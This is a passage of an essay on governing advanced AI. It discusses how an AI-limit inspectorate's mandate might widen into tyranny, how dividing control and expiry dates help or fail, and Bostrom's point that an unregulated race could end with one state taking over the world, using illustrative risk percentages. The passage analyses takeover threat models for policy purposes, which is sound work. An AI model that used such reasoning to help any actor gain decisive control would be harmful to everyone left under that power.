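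A narrow mandate can widen even if everyone means well. As algorithms improve, inspectors enforcing the same limit must inspect more and more buildings, and a ban on research requires them to watch researchers as well. The danger of tyranny is therefore a stronger argument against research bans and ever-lower limits than against inspecting a few hundred large sites. This danger also gives governments a reason to accept that some limits will eventually fail.

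Dividing control also helps. If one body sets the limits, another inspects and national governments enforce, nobody can control everything by capturing a single office. But this division slows the response when a powerful state is cheating.

An expiry date lets members reconsider an authority, which ends unless its supporters win a vote to continue it. But members may use that vote to make the arrangement permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and when it ended in 1995, members extended the treaty indefinitely. An expiry date also offers no protection against a ruler strong enough to ignore it, and if a limit on AI expired, the race could restart.

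The best reply to Caplan is Bostrom's point that a race could also end in one ruler. Caplan's figure of 0.1% assumes that the number of independent countries doesn't fall, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could reduce it to one. Suppose an unregulated race has a 10% chance of ending in a lasting tyranny. An inspectorate that cut this to 4%, but had a 3% chance of becoming a tyranny itself, would reduce the total risk to about 7%. If its chance of becoming one were 8%, the total would rise to about 12%. Nobody knows the real figures, but an inspectorate without weapons or a model of its own seems much less likely to take over the world than the winner of a race. A single joint project compares far less favourably, because it would have the systems that make a takeover possible.

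### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Caplan's argument would be much weaker if institutions with narrow mandates usually kept to them, which historians could check by comparing many institutions over decades. Military exercises could show how far machines can already replace the people whose refusal stops a coup. Researchers could also test Landemore's first stage by putting the same questions to similar groups of people through different companies' models. If the groups' conclusions depended on the model, nobody should treat the result as humanity's view.

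Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Two people might both believe that a ban would lower the chance of extinction by five percentage points and raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by five. One could favour the ban because people under a dictatorship are at least alive, while the other could reject it because a thousand years of oppression seems worse to them than extinction. They might also disagree about the girl in Azerbaijan if the project would make her rich on average but nobody had asked for her consent.
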